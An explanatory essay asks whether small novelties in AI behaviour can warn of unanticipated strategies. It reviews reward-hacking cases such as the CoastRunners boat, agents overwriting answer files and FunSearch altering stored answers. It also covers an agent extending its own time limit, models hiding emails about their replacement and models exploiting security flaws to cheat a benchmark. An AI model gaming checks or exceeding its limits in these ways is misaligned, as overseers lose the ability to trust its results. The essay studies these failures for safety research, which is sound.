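# Can Small-Scale Novelty in AI Behaviour Warn of Unanticipated Strategies in Agents?

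## The question and the ideas it rests on

In artificial intelligence, an *unanticipated strategy* is a way of reaching a goal that the people responsible for a system did not foresee. In a well-known case from 2016, researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained software to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that the researchers assumed a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the software found a secluded lagoon where it circled repeatedly, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than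 human players without having to finish the race.

The software was an *agent*, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, often with tools. The researchers trained it by *reinforcement learning* (RL), or trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the *reward*, and the training procedure makes rewarded behaviour more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for moving a mug towards the sink and negative reward for breaking it. In CoastRunners the reward was the game's own score, and the lagoon strategy was an *exploit*, an unanticipated strategy that earns the score or reward without doing the intended task. Earning reward through exploits is *reward hacking*. Some researchers prefer the term "specification gaming". *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues,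 2020) compares it to a student who gets the right answers by copying a classmate's homework but learns nothing.

AI systems also depart from habit in much smaller ways all the time. A chatbot makes an odd comparison, or a game-playing program tries a move that experienced players would pass over. A *micro-novelty* is a small departure, in an ordinary chat or game, from what a model or people usually produce. Something similar happened when the AI company Anthropic tested its model Claude 3 Opus by hiding a sentence about pizza toppings among many documents on programming and startups. The model found the sentence, as the test required, and added that someone might have put it there as a joke or to check whether it was paying attention. Alex Albert, one of the researchers, had never seen a language model do that. The remark came in a test rather than an ordinary chat, but it was similar in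 scale because it was unusual and nothing important depended on it.

Can measuring small-scale novelty in a model's behaviour help developers foresee unanticipated strategies? A *novelty score* measures how much an output or behaviour differs from a stated set of earlier ones, and researchers have several formulas for it. If models with high scores in chat or games later found more unforeseen strategies in serious work, developers would have an early warning that is easy to obtain. No known study has tested this directly by scoring a model's novelty in chat or games and then counting the unanticipated strategies it finds where the stakes are high. Nearly all the evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from case histories and experiments on related questions.

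One of those neighbouring questions, about cheating, is easy to mistake for this one. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported the claim that cheating on minor tasks is a sign of worse trouble in more important ones. That may be true, but cheating is different from novelty, because a model can cheat with a well-known trick or give a very strange answer while honestly attempting the task.

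### Unanticipated by whom

Whether a strategy is unanticipated depends on who is watching. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make the general point with a system that designs aircraft. To a mouse every design is new, but the mouse can learn nothing from it. A student of aerospace engineering finds the designs new and can learn from them, while an alien with vast knowledge of flight understands them at once and finds nothing new. The aircraft are the same in each case. (Hughes and colleagues build this into a formal definition of *open-endedness*, the property of a system that keeps producing things both new to an observer and learnable by that observer.)

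In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual experiments from the lasers, crystals and beam splitters in his laboratory. He wanted complex forms of entanglement, the quantum link that makes measurements on separate particles agree. He allowed the program two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons with three possible matching states, so he assumed the maximum was 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement. A week later the program had found an arrangement with ten. Krenn spent days discussing it with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, before he understood that the program had rediscovered a technique from a famous experiment of the early 1990s, which Krenn had never come across.

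So the result looked impossible to the developer, but a specialist in that older work might have recognised the method. Even the specialist would have learned something, because nobody had yet applied the technique to this kind of entanglement. Krenn and his colleagues later extended the idea by hand and published it.

This makes unanticipated strategies harder to predict. If the event to be predicted is "the developers were surprised", a better-read team will record fewer events from the same system. A fair test has to fix the observer first and write down what that observer expects. Krenn happened to have such a record, since he had a number in mind and the program beat it. The CoastRunners researchers had only an assumption, which the agent's behaviour exposed.

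The answer also depends on how specifically one describes the event. The research group Epoch AI discusses an incident in which OpenAI's models, to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, used at least three previously unknown security flaws in the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Epoch AI argues that the exact details would have been hard to predict, but that earlier tests and expert assessments had already led people to expect that models could carry out this kind of attack. Someone could therefore have foreseen that models would be capable of such an attack without foreseeing how they would do it. Measuring the models' skill also doesn't establish whether they would choose to use it.

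### New to the agent, new to the field

In *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes "psychological" creativity, where an idea is new to the person who has it, from "historical" creativity, where as far as anyone knows no one has had it before. Her example of the psychological kind is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The comparison is new to her, although Shakespeare made it first. Every historically creative idea is also psychologically creative, but the reverse is not true.

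For a machine, *new to the agent* means unlike the agent's own earlier attempts, and *new to the field* means unlike anything people have recorded. Boden also requires a creative idea to be valuable. Studying unanticipated strategies requires dropping that condition, because an exploit can be new to everyone and still have no value.

AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, produced both kinds of novelty in one training run. David Silver, who worked on it, recalls that over 40 days it discovered the corner patterns that human players had refined over thousands of years, which were new only to the agent. Later it dropped some of them for patterns that no human knew, which professionals now study.

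Whether a strategy counts as "new to the field" can depend on luck. In 2022, researchers found that their agents had learned a sophisticated form of extortion while playing a simple game of cooperation and betrayal over many rounds. Human theorists had described that strategy not long before. Dharna and colleagues point out that if the timing had been slightly different, the same result would have counted as a discovery made first by a machine. The agents had no knowledge of the theory, so they would have behaved the same way in either case.

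Boden also distinguishes three kinds of surprise. An event may be surprising because it is improbable, like a 100-to-1 outsider winning the Derby. An idea may be surprising because it fits a familiar style in a way nobody had noticed was possible. Or an idea may seem impossible until someone has it, which is close to what Krenn felt about his tenth dimension. A novelty score that measures distance from earlier outputs is best suited to detecting the first kind. It has no obvious way to show that an observer was wrong about what was possible.

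### Which model, when, and which run

"Predicting unanticipated strategies" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

A prediction between systems identifies which of several models will find strategies that nobody foresaw. In one example, researchers set agents the task of reaching a character called the Oracle, several levels down in the 1987 dungeon game NetHack. An agent trained with a new method succeeded 40 percent of the time, far more often than in earlier attempts. Inspection showed that it was staying on the first level, where it killed and ate a monster called a yellow mold. This made its character hallucinate, so that nearby monsters took on random appearances. Eventually one looked like the Oracle, and the automatic check counted the task as done. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick in the same environment. A prediction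 between systems would have picked out this agent in advance.

Current models differ enough to make such predictions worth attempting. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the safety firm Gray Swan, which ran models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra engaged in reward hacking in 0.8 percent of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. But testers can count only the shortcuts they know how to recognise, so a model's rate of known kinds of cheating may not match its rate of finding strategies that would surprise them.

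A different prediction is when, during training, a single model will start to use a new strategy. For AlphaGo Zero, this would have meant predicting the day it began to abandon the human corner patterns. For an exploit, it means predicting the *onset*, the training step at which the exploit becomes common by some stated threshold.

The remaining prediction is about which runs of an already trained model will lead to unforeseen behaviour. The AI Scientist is a system that proposes machine learning research ideas, writes and runs the code, and drafts the papers. It produced hundreds of papers in a week. Its developers gave each experiment a two-hour limit. In one run, the system edited its code so that the script kept relaunching itself until it crashed. In another, it ran out of time and tried to extend the limit, where a programmer might have made the experiment faster. The developers saw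 such behaviour only occasionally, so someone monitoring the system would have wanted to know which runs to watch.

These predictions serve different decisions: which model to deploy, when to stop training and inspect, and which run to interrupt. A novelty score can also work for one prediction and fail for another. Suppose model A gives stranger answers than model B and also finds more exploits. Within A, the strange runs might still be harmless, with odd variable names and eccentric prose, while the exploit appears in a run that looks ordinary until its last edit. The score would then help in choosing between A and B but would be useless or even misleading for monitoring A. Researchers can also collect thousands of runs from one model, but a comparison across models may rest on a dozen or two data points.

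### Welcome discoveries and exploits

Many unanticipated strategies are what people hoped for. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played Move 37, which experts took for a mistake but which proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues compare it with the behaviour of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the block over. They place both on a single spectrum of unexpected solutions and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. The difference is whether the specification captured what people wanted, which depends on their purpose. The flipped block is a success for someone who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can maximise a reward.

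The same system can produce both useful discoveries and ways to game its evaluation. FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, pairs a language model that writes programs with an automatic evaluator that grades them. The researchers applied it to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. They noticed a symmetry in the programs it wrote, narrowed the search accordingly, and obtained the largest improvement in 20 years to the known lower bound. Alex Novikov, a team member, reports that FunSearch also found where the correct answer was stored in memory for comparison, and altered it to make it easier to match.

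Some cases fit neither label. When DeepMind and Swiss physicists trained an agent to control the plasma in a fusion reactor, it held the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. It did so partly with magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new and asked the team never to use it again. The agent broke an unwritten constraint that every engineer took for granted, but it did the task it was given, so by the definition above this was not an exploit.

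A novelty score alone contains no information about any of this. Move 37, the flipped block and the coils could all be far from earlier behaviour. A laboratory that stopped every run with a high score might lose another discovery like the cap set. If most alarms were harmless or welcome, the staff would soon stop checking them and would miss the altered memory. A useful warning has to separate these cases, or at least flag few enough for a person to separate them.

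Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether small-scale novelty can warn of unanticipated strategies. On one view, small and large discoveries come from the same process of variation and search, so a model that often produces micro-novelties should also be more likely to find unanticipated strategies. On a second view, exploits come from training pressure and available loopholes, so examining the reward and the environment is more useful than measuring how unusual a model's chats are. On a third, new strategies appear abruptly, once a missing ability or other component is in place, without small signs beforehand.

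## The view that small and large discoveries come from one process

To expect small novelties to carry information about larger ones, we need an account of how learning systems come to do surprising things. David Silver gave one in a 2020 interview about AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, which both improved through *self-play*, or playing against themselves. As Dharna and colleagues summarise his account, the program constantly tries new strategies and adopts whatever works well at its current level. It builds these "micro discoveries" on one another millions of times and eventually arrives at ideas that no human has had.

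On this account, large discoveries come from the same process as micro-novelties and differ mainly in how many earlier finds they build on. A program that produces many small novelties would then be searching more widely or faster than one that produces few, so counting them would give an observer some evidence about what the program might discover later.

### Move 37 and the corner openings

Move 37 shows how little can separate a small discovery from a large one. Go players learn from a young age to play a move called the shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Lucas Baker, who was narrating the match for colleagues in DeepMind's London office, stopped talking for a moment. Marc Lanctot, who was in the room, remembers that they were unsure for the next hour or two how the game would go.

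When AlphaGo played the move, it was one odd stone in one game. It became a famous strategic idea only after the rest of the game made its purpose clear. This supports the view, because the same event was first a micro-novelty and then an unanticipated strategy. But it also poses a problem for anyone who wants to use the view, because beginners often play moves that no professional would choose, and at the time even experts could not tell this one from a blunder.

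AlphaGo Zero comes closer to showing a sequence, since it replaced some of the human corner openings only after rediscovering them. Someone who saw the human openings appear within weeks could reasonably have forecast, from discoveries new only to the agent, that the program would go further than humans had. They could not have forecast from this which openings it would drop. Silver also presents the timeline in retrospect, not as a prediction made at the time.

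Silver's mechanism, however, applies much more directly to novelty during training than to novelty in chat. Training keeps a micro-discovery because it helps to win games, and the next one builds on it. When a finished chatbot produces a micro-novelty, such as an odd comparison, the model normally stays the same, so the next conversation starts from the same place. Hughes and colleagues point out that developers periodically retrain models on data that includes the models' own interactions, so some accumulation is possible.

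Small discoveries can also build into large ones less steadily than the Go story suggests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from a field in which computers copy, vary and select programs or designs. In one experiment, Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida, a digital world of self-copying programs, to study how such programs might evolve the hardest logical function available, which checks whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. About half of the populations evolved it, each in a different way, using from 17 to 43 instructions. Several of the routes included mutations that made the program worse. In two cases, a mutation halved a program's fitness before a later mutation completed the function. An observer who tracked only small improvements would have dismissed those harmful mutations as failures.

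Another story comes from Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by choosing which ones to mutate and combine. Kenneth Stanley, one of its makers, was working from an image that looked like an alien's face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now resembled wheels. He soon bred a picture of a car. The lowered eyes were a small departure that led to the car, but nothing distinguished them until Stanley happened to see wheels. Both stories are reasons to record departures of every kind, good and bad, although this produces a long list of departures that lead to no larger discovery.

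### A definition with an observer in it

Hughes and colleagues' formal definition of open-endedness clarifies what an observer can and cannot learn from a series of novelties. A *system* produces a sequence of *artifacts*, $X_1, X_2, X_3, \ldots$ For AlphaGo, these are the successive versions of the program during training. An *observer* has seen every artifact up to time $t$ and uses them to predict a later one, $X_T$. The *loss*, $\ell(t,T)$, measures how wrong that prediction is, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over anything random in the artifacts.

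The system shows *novelty* if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words, freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment and pick any later artifact. Somewhere beyond it there is another that the observer would predict even less well. The system is *learnable* if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall T>t'>t:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

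Here the artifact stays the same while the observer's knowledge grows, and a longer history lets the observer predict the artifact better. A system is open-ended for a given observer if it meets both conditions.

Suppose a single number sums up a game program's style, such as how aggressively it plays. Each day of training moves the number up or down by 1, with equal chances. The best guess for any future day is the last value observed. If the loss is the squared difference between the guess and the outcome, each day between the last observation (day $t$) and the predicted day (day $T$) adds 1 to the expected loss, which is therefore $T-t$.

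| Observer has watched up to | Expected loss for day 5 | Day 6 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Day 3 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Day 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The losses grow along each row, which is novelty, and shrink down each column, which is learnability.

### What an observer can learn from small novelties

In the example, two more days of watching cut the expected loss for day 10 from 8 to 6. But the expected loss for the next day is always 1, however long the observer has watched. Learnability compares two predictions of the same artifact, so it does not require each new artifact to be less surprising than the one before. A developer could therefore get steadily better at predicting a particular future version of a model and still find something unexpected in every new version.

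The observer in the example has also learned little. The number drifts at random, which nobody would call invention, yet it meets both conditions. The history shows only the program's current position. Knowing that position makes a forecast for next week less wrong, but it doesn't help predict which direction the program will move in.

Hughes and colleagues use the example of a television to show why both conditions matter. An observer watching static soon learns its statistics and finds nothing new in it. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary, unrelated channels, the picture stays novel, but the observer never gets better at predicting it. A score that measures only distance from earlier outputs could keep rating the constantly switched television highly.

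Something like this happened when Peter Whidden trained an agent to play the video game *Pokémon Red*. He rewarded it whenever the screen looked unlike any screen in its memory. The agent quickly left the first room and then stayed in the starting town, beside animated water and flowers whose movements kept producing "new" screens. It moved on once Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new.

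What the observer learns also depends on the choice of loss. Hughes and colleagues compare an open-ended system to a laboratory, and its observer to a student at another laboratory who reads its papers. The student may ignore the font and study the method. Similarly, a monitor whose loss covers a chatbot's choice of words will improve at predicting words. The definition also applies to one sequence of artifacts at a time. If a chatbot's conversations form one sequence and an agent's strategies at work form another, the learnability of the first does not imply that the observer can predict the second.

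Learning can come too late even within a single sequence. In 2017 Libratus, a poker program from a team led by Noam Brown, played top professionals at two-player Texas hold'em. At the end of each day the team gave the professionals a log of the cards the program had held in every hand, whereas a player normally sees perhaps a third of an opponent's hands. The professionals still lost, troubled partly by how often the program bet as much as 10,000 dollars when the pot held only one or two hundred. Good players had long associated such "overbets" with bad play. Overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games, so people did learn from the program, but not in time to win the match.

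Observers can also fall behind. An average Go player would at some point stop learning from a self-taught program, because its moves would become too strange to imitate. As systems surpass the people who watch them, seeing more of a system's past behaviour stops helping those people learn from it, and Hughes and colleagues warn that informed oversight then fails too.

Actual systems do not produce novelty forever either. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its novelty levelled off after about a month. In 2024 they also judged that the language models of the time were not open-ended, because the models learned from fixed datasets and an observer who could model the data would eventually find nothing new in the output. That judgement fits current models less well, because developers now train them further by reinforcement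 learning, and Dharna and colleagues cite important open problems that AI has since solved on its own.

Finally, a system can keep producing novelties without having explored everything. Researchers looking for weaknesses in rebuilt versions of AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, found strategies that beat them and that amateurs could learn. Someone who had studied only the novelties in the program's own play would have had little reason to expect such a simple weakness.

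### Two collections of surprises

It is easier to tell whether surprises of this kind are common, and two collections of stories provide the evidence. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, covering the work of more than 50 researchers in digital evolution. They define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations. In one story, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to evolve ways of moving over land, so he selected for average ground speed. Instead, he got tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over.

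*AI Finds A Way*, Dharna and colleagues' August 2026 sequel, extends the collection to deep learning, reinforcement learning and language models. Its 26 anecdotes represent the work of more than 100 researchers, and 16 of the anecdotes are new accounts from the scientists involved. The paper mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a model will deceive or blackmail someone, because Dharna and colleagues wanted surprises that turned up while researchers were pursuing something else.

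The claims in the two collections differ. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise in digital evolution is "common, rather than a rare exception", and they leave measuring its frequency to later work, perhaps a survey. They make no direct claim about prediction, but they remark that experienced researchers develop better intuitions, though new experiments still surprise them.

Dharna and colleagues go further and argue that one process of optimisation produces both the breakthroughs and the exploits, since it "does not distinguish between a brilliant insight and a clever loophole". They also suggest that stronger search uncovers exploits that weaker search misses. Researchers offered the same explanation, as speculation, for the NetHack agent that hallucinated its way to the Oracle. Hughes and colleagues claim that if a system is open-ended for an observer, then its history helps that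 observer predict it. They propose to measure open-endedness by how well people can predict a system, which is close to the experiment one would want, but they do not run it. None of these authors claims that a count of micro-novelties forecasts unanticipated strategies.

An older story in the new collection comes close to showing an observer who learns from one surprise and is then surprised again. Bowen Baker and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. The first version had no outer boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards with it forever. The researchers added a boundary and a penalty for leaving the play area, and the agents then developed the kind of tactics the researchers had hoped for, such as blocking doorways with boxes. Later the seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, and the hiders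 learned to push ramps out through the boundary by hitting the corner at just the right angle.

The first exploit was a useful warning that the agents would use any gap in the simulation, but it gave no sign that a box could serve as a vehicle. It was also already a fairly large exploit, so the case is better evidence on whether one exploit warns of another than on whether micro-novelties warn of exploits.

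### Why a shared cause may not give a usable warning

The collections cannot show how often small novelties lead to nothing. Dharna et al. asked colleagues for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and approached some researchers they already knew had one. Nobody sent in runs where an agent did something slightly odd and then trained normally. Without those runs, there is no way to calculate how much a small novelty raises the chance of a surprise.

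Looking back only at runs that ended in a surprise can make micro-novelties seem much more predictive than they are. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 training runs, 900 include at least one micro-novelty, and 10 of those 900 end in an unanticipated strategy. None of the other 100 runs do. Every account of a surprise could then truthfully mention an earlier micro-novelty, but a developer who saw one would have learned only that the chance of a surprise was 1.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

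Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened, makes this worse. Lehman and colleagues mention it because they worry that readers will find the surprises they report obvious. It also affects anyone who looks through old logs after an exploit, when almost any earlier oddity will look like a warning.

Even if Dharna and colleagues are right that one process produces both small and large surprises, the small ones may not show when a large one is coming. Small and large earthquakes, for example, come from the same faults. Because the ratio of small to large earthquakes is fairly stable, seismologists can use counts of small ones to estimate how often large ones will strike a region. The counts are much less useful for predicting when the next large one will strike. No one has established such a ratio for AI systems. If one exists, it would be more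 useful for comparing models than for deciding when to stop training or which run to interrupt.

A shared cause also cannot explain differences between agents it affects equally. Suppose stronger optimisation leads to more micro-novelties and more exploits. The two would then rise together across a mixture of lightly and heavily trained agents. But among ten agents with equally heavy training, the exploits might depend on something else, such as whether the targets in a boat race reappear. And if the strength of optimisation is what matters, developers could try to measure it directly, which might make a novelty score redundant. The view would be stronger if models turned out to have a general creativity factor, a single trait that made some of them more inventive than others at every kind of task.

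Some surprises seem to arrive without any build-up. Lehman and colleagues describe experiments with GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software. It scored each candidate program by how closely its output matched the correct answers, which were stored in files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once, although the programs were plainly still broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and after that every program received a perfect score. Small changes must have come before the deletion, as in any evolutionary run, but it is hard to see which of them an observer could have recognised as a step towards it.

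The best evidence that earlier surprises carry usable information is that some recur. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved walking styles for a simulated six-legged robot. They sorted the styles by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and assumed that the robot could not walk with all its feet in the air. The search found a style in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues published the story in 2018. Several years later Sumeet Batra and colleagues ran a similar search on a simulated humanoid and made the same assumption. When they removed the rule that ended a trial if the robot fell, it dropped to the ground and slid along on its hips.

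Someone who knew about the first surprise and saw the resemblance could therefore have foreseen the second, without measuring how unusual the humanoid's earlier gaits were. The clearest clue was the instruction, given to both searches, to cover the whole range of foot contact, down to zero. Batra's team had also just removed the rule against falling over.

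## The view that exploits come from training pressure and available loopholes

A rival view is that, regardless of the system's inventiveness, an exploit appears when the scoring has a loophole, the system makes enough attempts to find it by chance, and training reinforces whatever scored well. This view generalises from cases like that of Batra's humanoid, where the best clues to the exploit were in the task.

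Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that loopholes arise because training compresses the many things people want from an answer, such as truth, clarity and safety, into a single number. Very different behaviours can then earn the same score, as when a weak grader gives full marks to both a valid proof and a fabricated argument. Training pushes the model towards whichever is easier to produce. The US standards agency NIST says the designers of training tasks have to stop models from settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

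If the reward and the environment determine which exploit appears, different agents should find the same one. Many agents in a 2021 NetHack competition did. The game awards points for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending through the dungeon, although the real aim is to carry an amulet back to the surface. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters.

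### How a rare exploit comes to dominate

In a made-up case, a coding agent works on problems that an automatic test marks as pass or fail. Its honest programs pass half the time. Once in 1,000 attempts it overwrites the file of expected answers instead, and those attempts always pass. After each round of training, each approach becomes more or less common in proportion to how often it passed. If $p$ is the exploit's share of all attempts and $h$ is the pass rate of honest work, the exploit's share in the next round is

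$$p' = \frac{p}{p + h(1-p)}.$$

Each round therefore multiplies the ratio of exploits to honest attempts by $1/h$. If honest work passes half the time ($h = 1/2$), the ratio doubles each round. Starting from 1 to 999, it reaches 1,024 to 999 after ten rounds, and exploits are in the majority.

| Honest pass rate | Exploits at the start | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Rounds to reach a majority |
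|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 66 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 51% | 99.9% | 10 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3 |

The formula has no term for originality. Overwriting the answers could be the oldest trick in programming or something nobody had ever done, and it would spread at the same speed. What matters is how much better it scores than honest work, so exploits spread fastest on problems the agent can't yet solve. (Real training is messier. Honest work usually improves along the way, which slows the exploit down, and what the agent learns on one problem affects its behaviour on others.)

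The number of attempts in training is also limited, and reward can reinforce an exploit only after the agent has tried it. If an exploit has a 1-in-1,000 chance of appearing in each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 6 percent in 64 attempts and 63 percent in 1,000. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that more attempts per problem can make exploitation start earlier in real training runs. Rarity matters much less once the exploit has appeared. By the same formula, if honest work passes half the time, an exploit that starts at one in a million takes 20 rounds to reach a majority, compared with 10 for one that starts at one in 1,000.

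Sometimes a model never finds an available loophole. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training runs in which the grader had a known bias. In one it favoured a polite closing tone, and in another it favoured rigid formatting in answers to medical questions. The models did not discover the advantage within the normal training time, and no reward hacking developed. The researchers attribute this to how rarely the models wrote that way on their own, and expect that much longer training would be needed.

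Models that have finished training also take shortcuts more often when the task is harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks involving files and software tools, then harder versions with more data, tighter limits and the same available shortcuts. Every model's exploit rate rose on the harder versions. OpenAI's o3 went from 11.8 to 19.6 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 1.8 percent, though an increase as small as Sonnet's could be due to chance in a single model. The models were not being trained during the test, so it does not check the formula directly, but difficulty had the effect the formula would lead one to expect.

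### Two exploits in StarCraft

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced 14 tests for teams of learning agents, each a small battle in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, sees only what is near it, and can do little more than move, attack or stop. A script built into the game controls the enemy. By default, the agents earn reward for damaging and killing enemy units, with a bonus for winning the battle.

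Some enemy units are Protoss, a race whose shields recover when they haven't been hit for a while. The reward counted damage to both shields and health. Mikayel Samvelyan recalls that the agents passed up chances to finish off Protoss units, and instead repeatedly let the shields recover and attacked again. Suppose a unit has 100 points of health and 50 of shield. Destroying it at once yields 150 points of damage, but stripping its shield ten times yields 500, and the agents can still destroy it afterwards if the time limit allows.

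The team's other surprise came from the simulator. Jakob Foerster, a co-author, remembers that the reward was rising and the researchers thought training was going to plan. When they watched the battles, they saw the agents' units running out of the area where the agents could control them. The simulator then handed the units back to the game's built-in program, which played fairly well and did the fighting for the agents. The researchers changed the boundary rules so that the program could no longer take over.

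Dharna and colleagues place this second exploit after the repair of the first. Foerster's own account places it in the first experiments, before the team gave points for intermediate progress such as damage, so the order is uncertain. If Foerster is right, the case fits the view even better, because the exploit would have changed with the reward while the kind of agent stayed much the same. When only winning is rewarded, farming shields earns nothing and borrowing a competent player earns a great deal, but farming shields earns points once damage is rewarded.

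Neither exploit required an unusual action. In the published training set-up, agents start by choosing every action at random, and after 50,000 steps they still choose about one in 20 that way, so some were bound to cross the boundary or leave a damaged enemy alone. The shield trick might also have been hard to detect with a novelty score. One of the 14 tests, in which three units face five, can only be won by "kiting", which means drawing enemies into a chase and attacking them along the way. An agent that backs off to let a shield recover could look much like one that is kiting well.

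### A test with eight settings

The StarCraft agents learned their exploits in the same environment where researchers found them. Language models, however, are used after their training has finished, on tasks that were not part of it. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of which involve no coding, to measure how often such models exploit a flawed task.

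| Setting | Situation | What counts as an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | The model should send every customer a link for rating its work | Leaving out the link more often for hostile customers than for friendly ones |
| Email assistant | A colleague's email suggests that the user replace the assistant | Hiding it more often than a similar email about a different tool |
| Sales | The day's valid orders fall short of the quota | Reaching the quota by recording an invalid sale |
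| Multiple choice, revealed score | The prompt says that a particular wrong answer will score best | Choosing that answer |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | A bad action would earn a high reward | Choosing that action |
| Data entry (coding) | One of the articles to summarise is missing | Inventing a summary that passes the automatic check |
| Programming, easy and hard (two coding settings) | One of the tests expects a wrong output | Submitting code that passes every test |

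All the leading models exploited the task at least sometimes in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest overall rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. These models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

The most important comparison for this view is between the models in four openly available pairs. Developers had made the second model in each pair by using RL to train the first to reason through problems, on tasks that included maths and coding. The exploit rate rose in all four pairs, by between 32 and 170 percent. The smallest rise was in a pair whose first model had already learned from other models' written reasoning, and the next smallest was 56 percent. On average, the rate rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and by 43 percent in the others.

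Exploits therefore increased most in the kind of work on which developers had trained the models, as one would expect if reward had reinforced them there. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not see the training runs, so they can't say whether the models carried over tricks that had earned reward or whether learning to reason at length encourages exploits by itself. Part of the rise may also have occurred because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. OpenAI has evidence that RL makes models more attentive to their graders. At several points in one training run, its researchers measured how strongly a model favoured its grader's preferences over the conflicting preferences of another authority. This bias towards the grader grew during training, while the model continued to show little preference among other authorities.

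The effect of RL training on exploit rates depends heavily on the test. Thaman found that DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6 percent, while R1-Zero, a sibling whose later training relied on RL, had a rate of 13.9 percent, more than twenty times as high. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a rise of only 56 percent from V3 to the related model R1. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, calls Thaman's comparison suggestive and warns against pooling exploit rates from different tasks and set-ups.

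If models found exploits by thinking hard, a larger reasoning budget should produce many more of them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues raised the budget from 2,480 to 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for some models, and the effort level from low to high for others. All six models exploited more with more reasoning, but the margins of error overlapped for three. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning led to fewer exploits. The two Claude models had their highest exploit rates, or tied them, with no reasoning.

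Changing the instructions reduced exploits more. In the three coding settings, where honest success was impossible, the researchers told the models that they could skip the task or stop. In data entry, this brought the exploit rate below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7 percent. It worked less well in the programming settings, and for models not made by OpenAI or xAI, the overall effect ranged from none to a slight increase in exploits. Explicitly forbidding the specific exploit reduced the rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Exploits nearly disappeared in the sales setting but fell less in programming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect weaker results in real use because someone must know about an exploit beforehand to forbid it.

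### What the view predicts about novelty scores

On this view, a score for how strange a model's chats or games are should do little to improve a forecast of its exploits once the forecaster knows how developers trained the model and which loopholes the task contains. The score would have low *incremental validity*, which is how much a measure improves a prediction beyond what existing measures provide.

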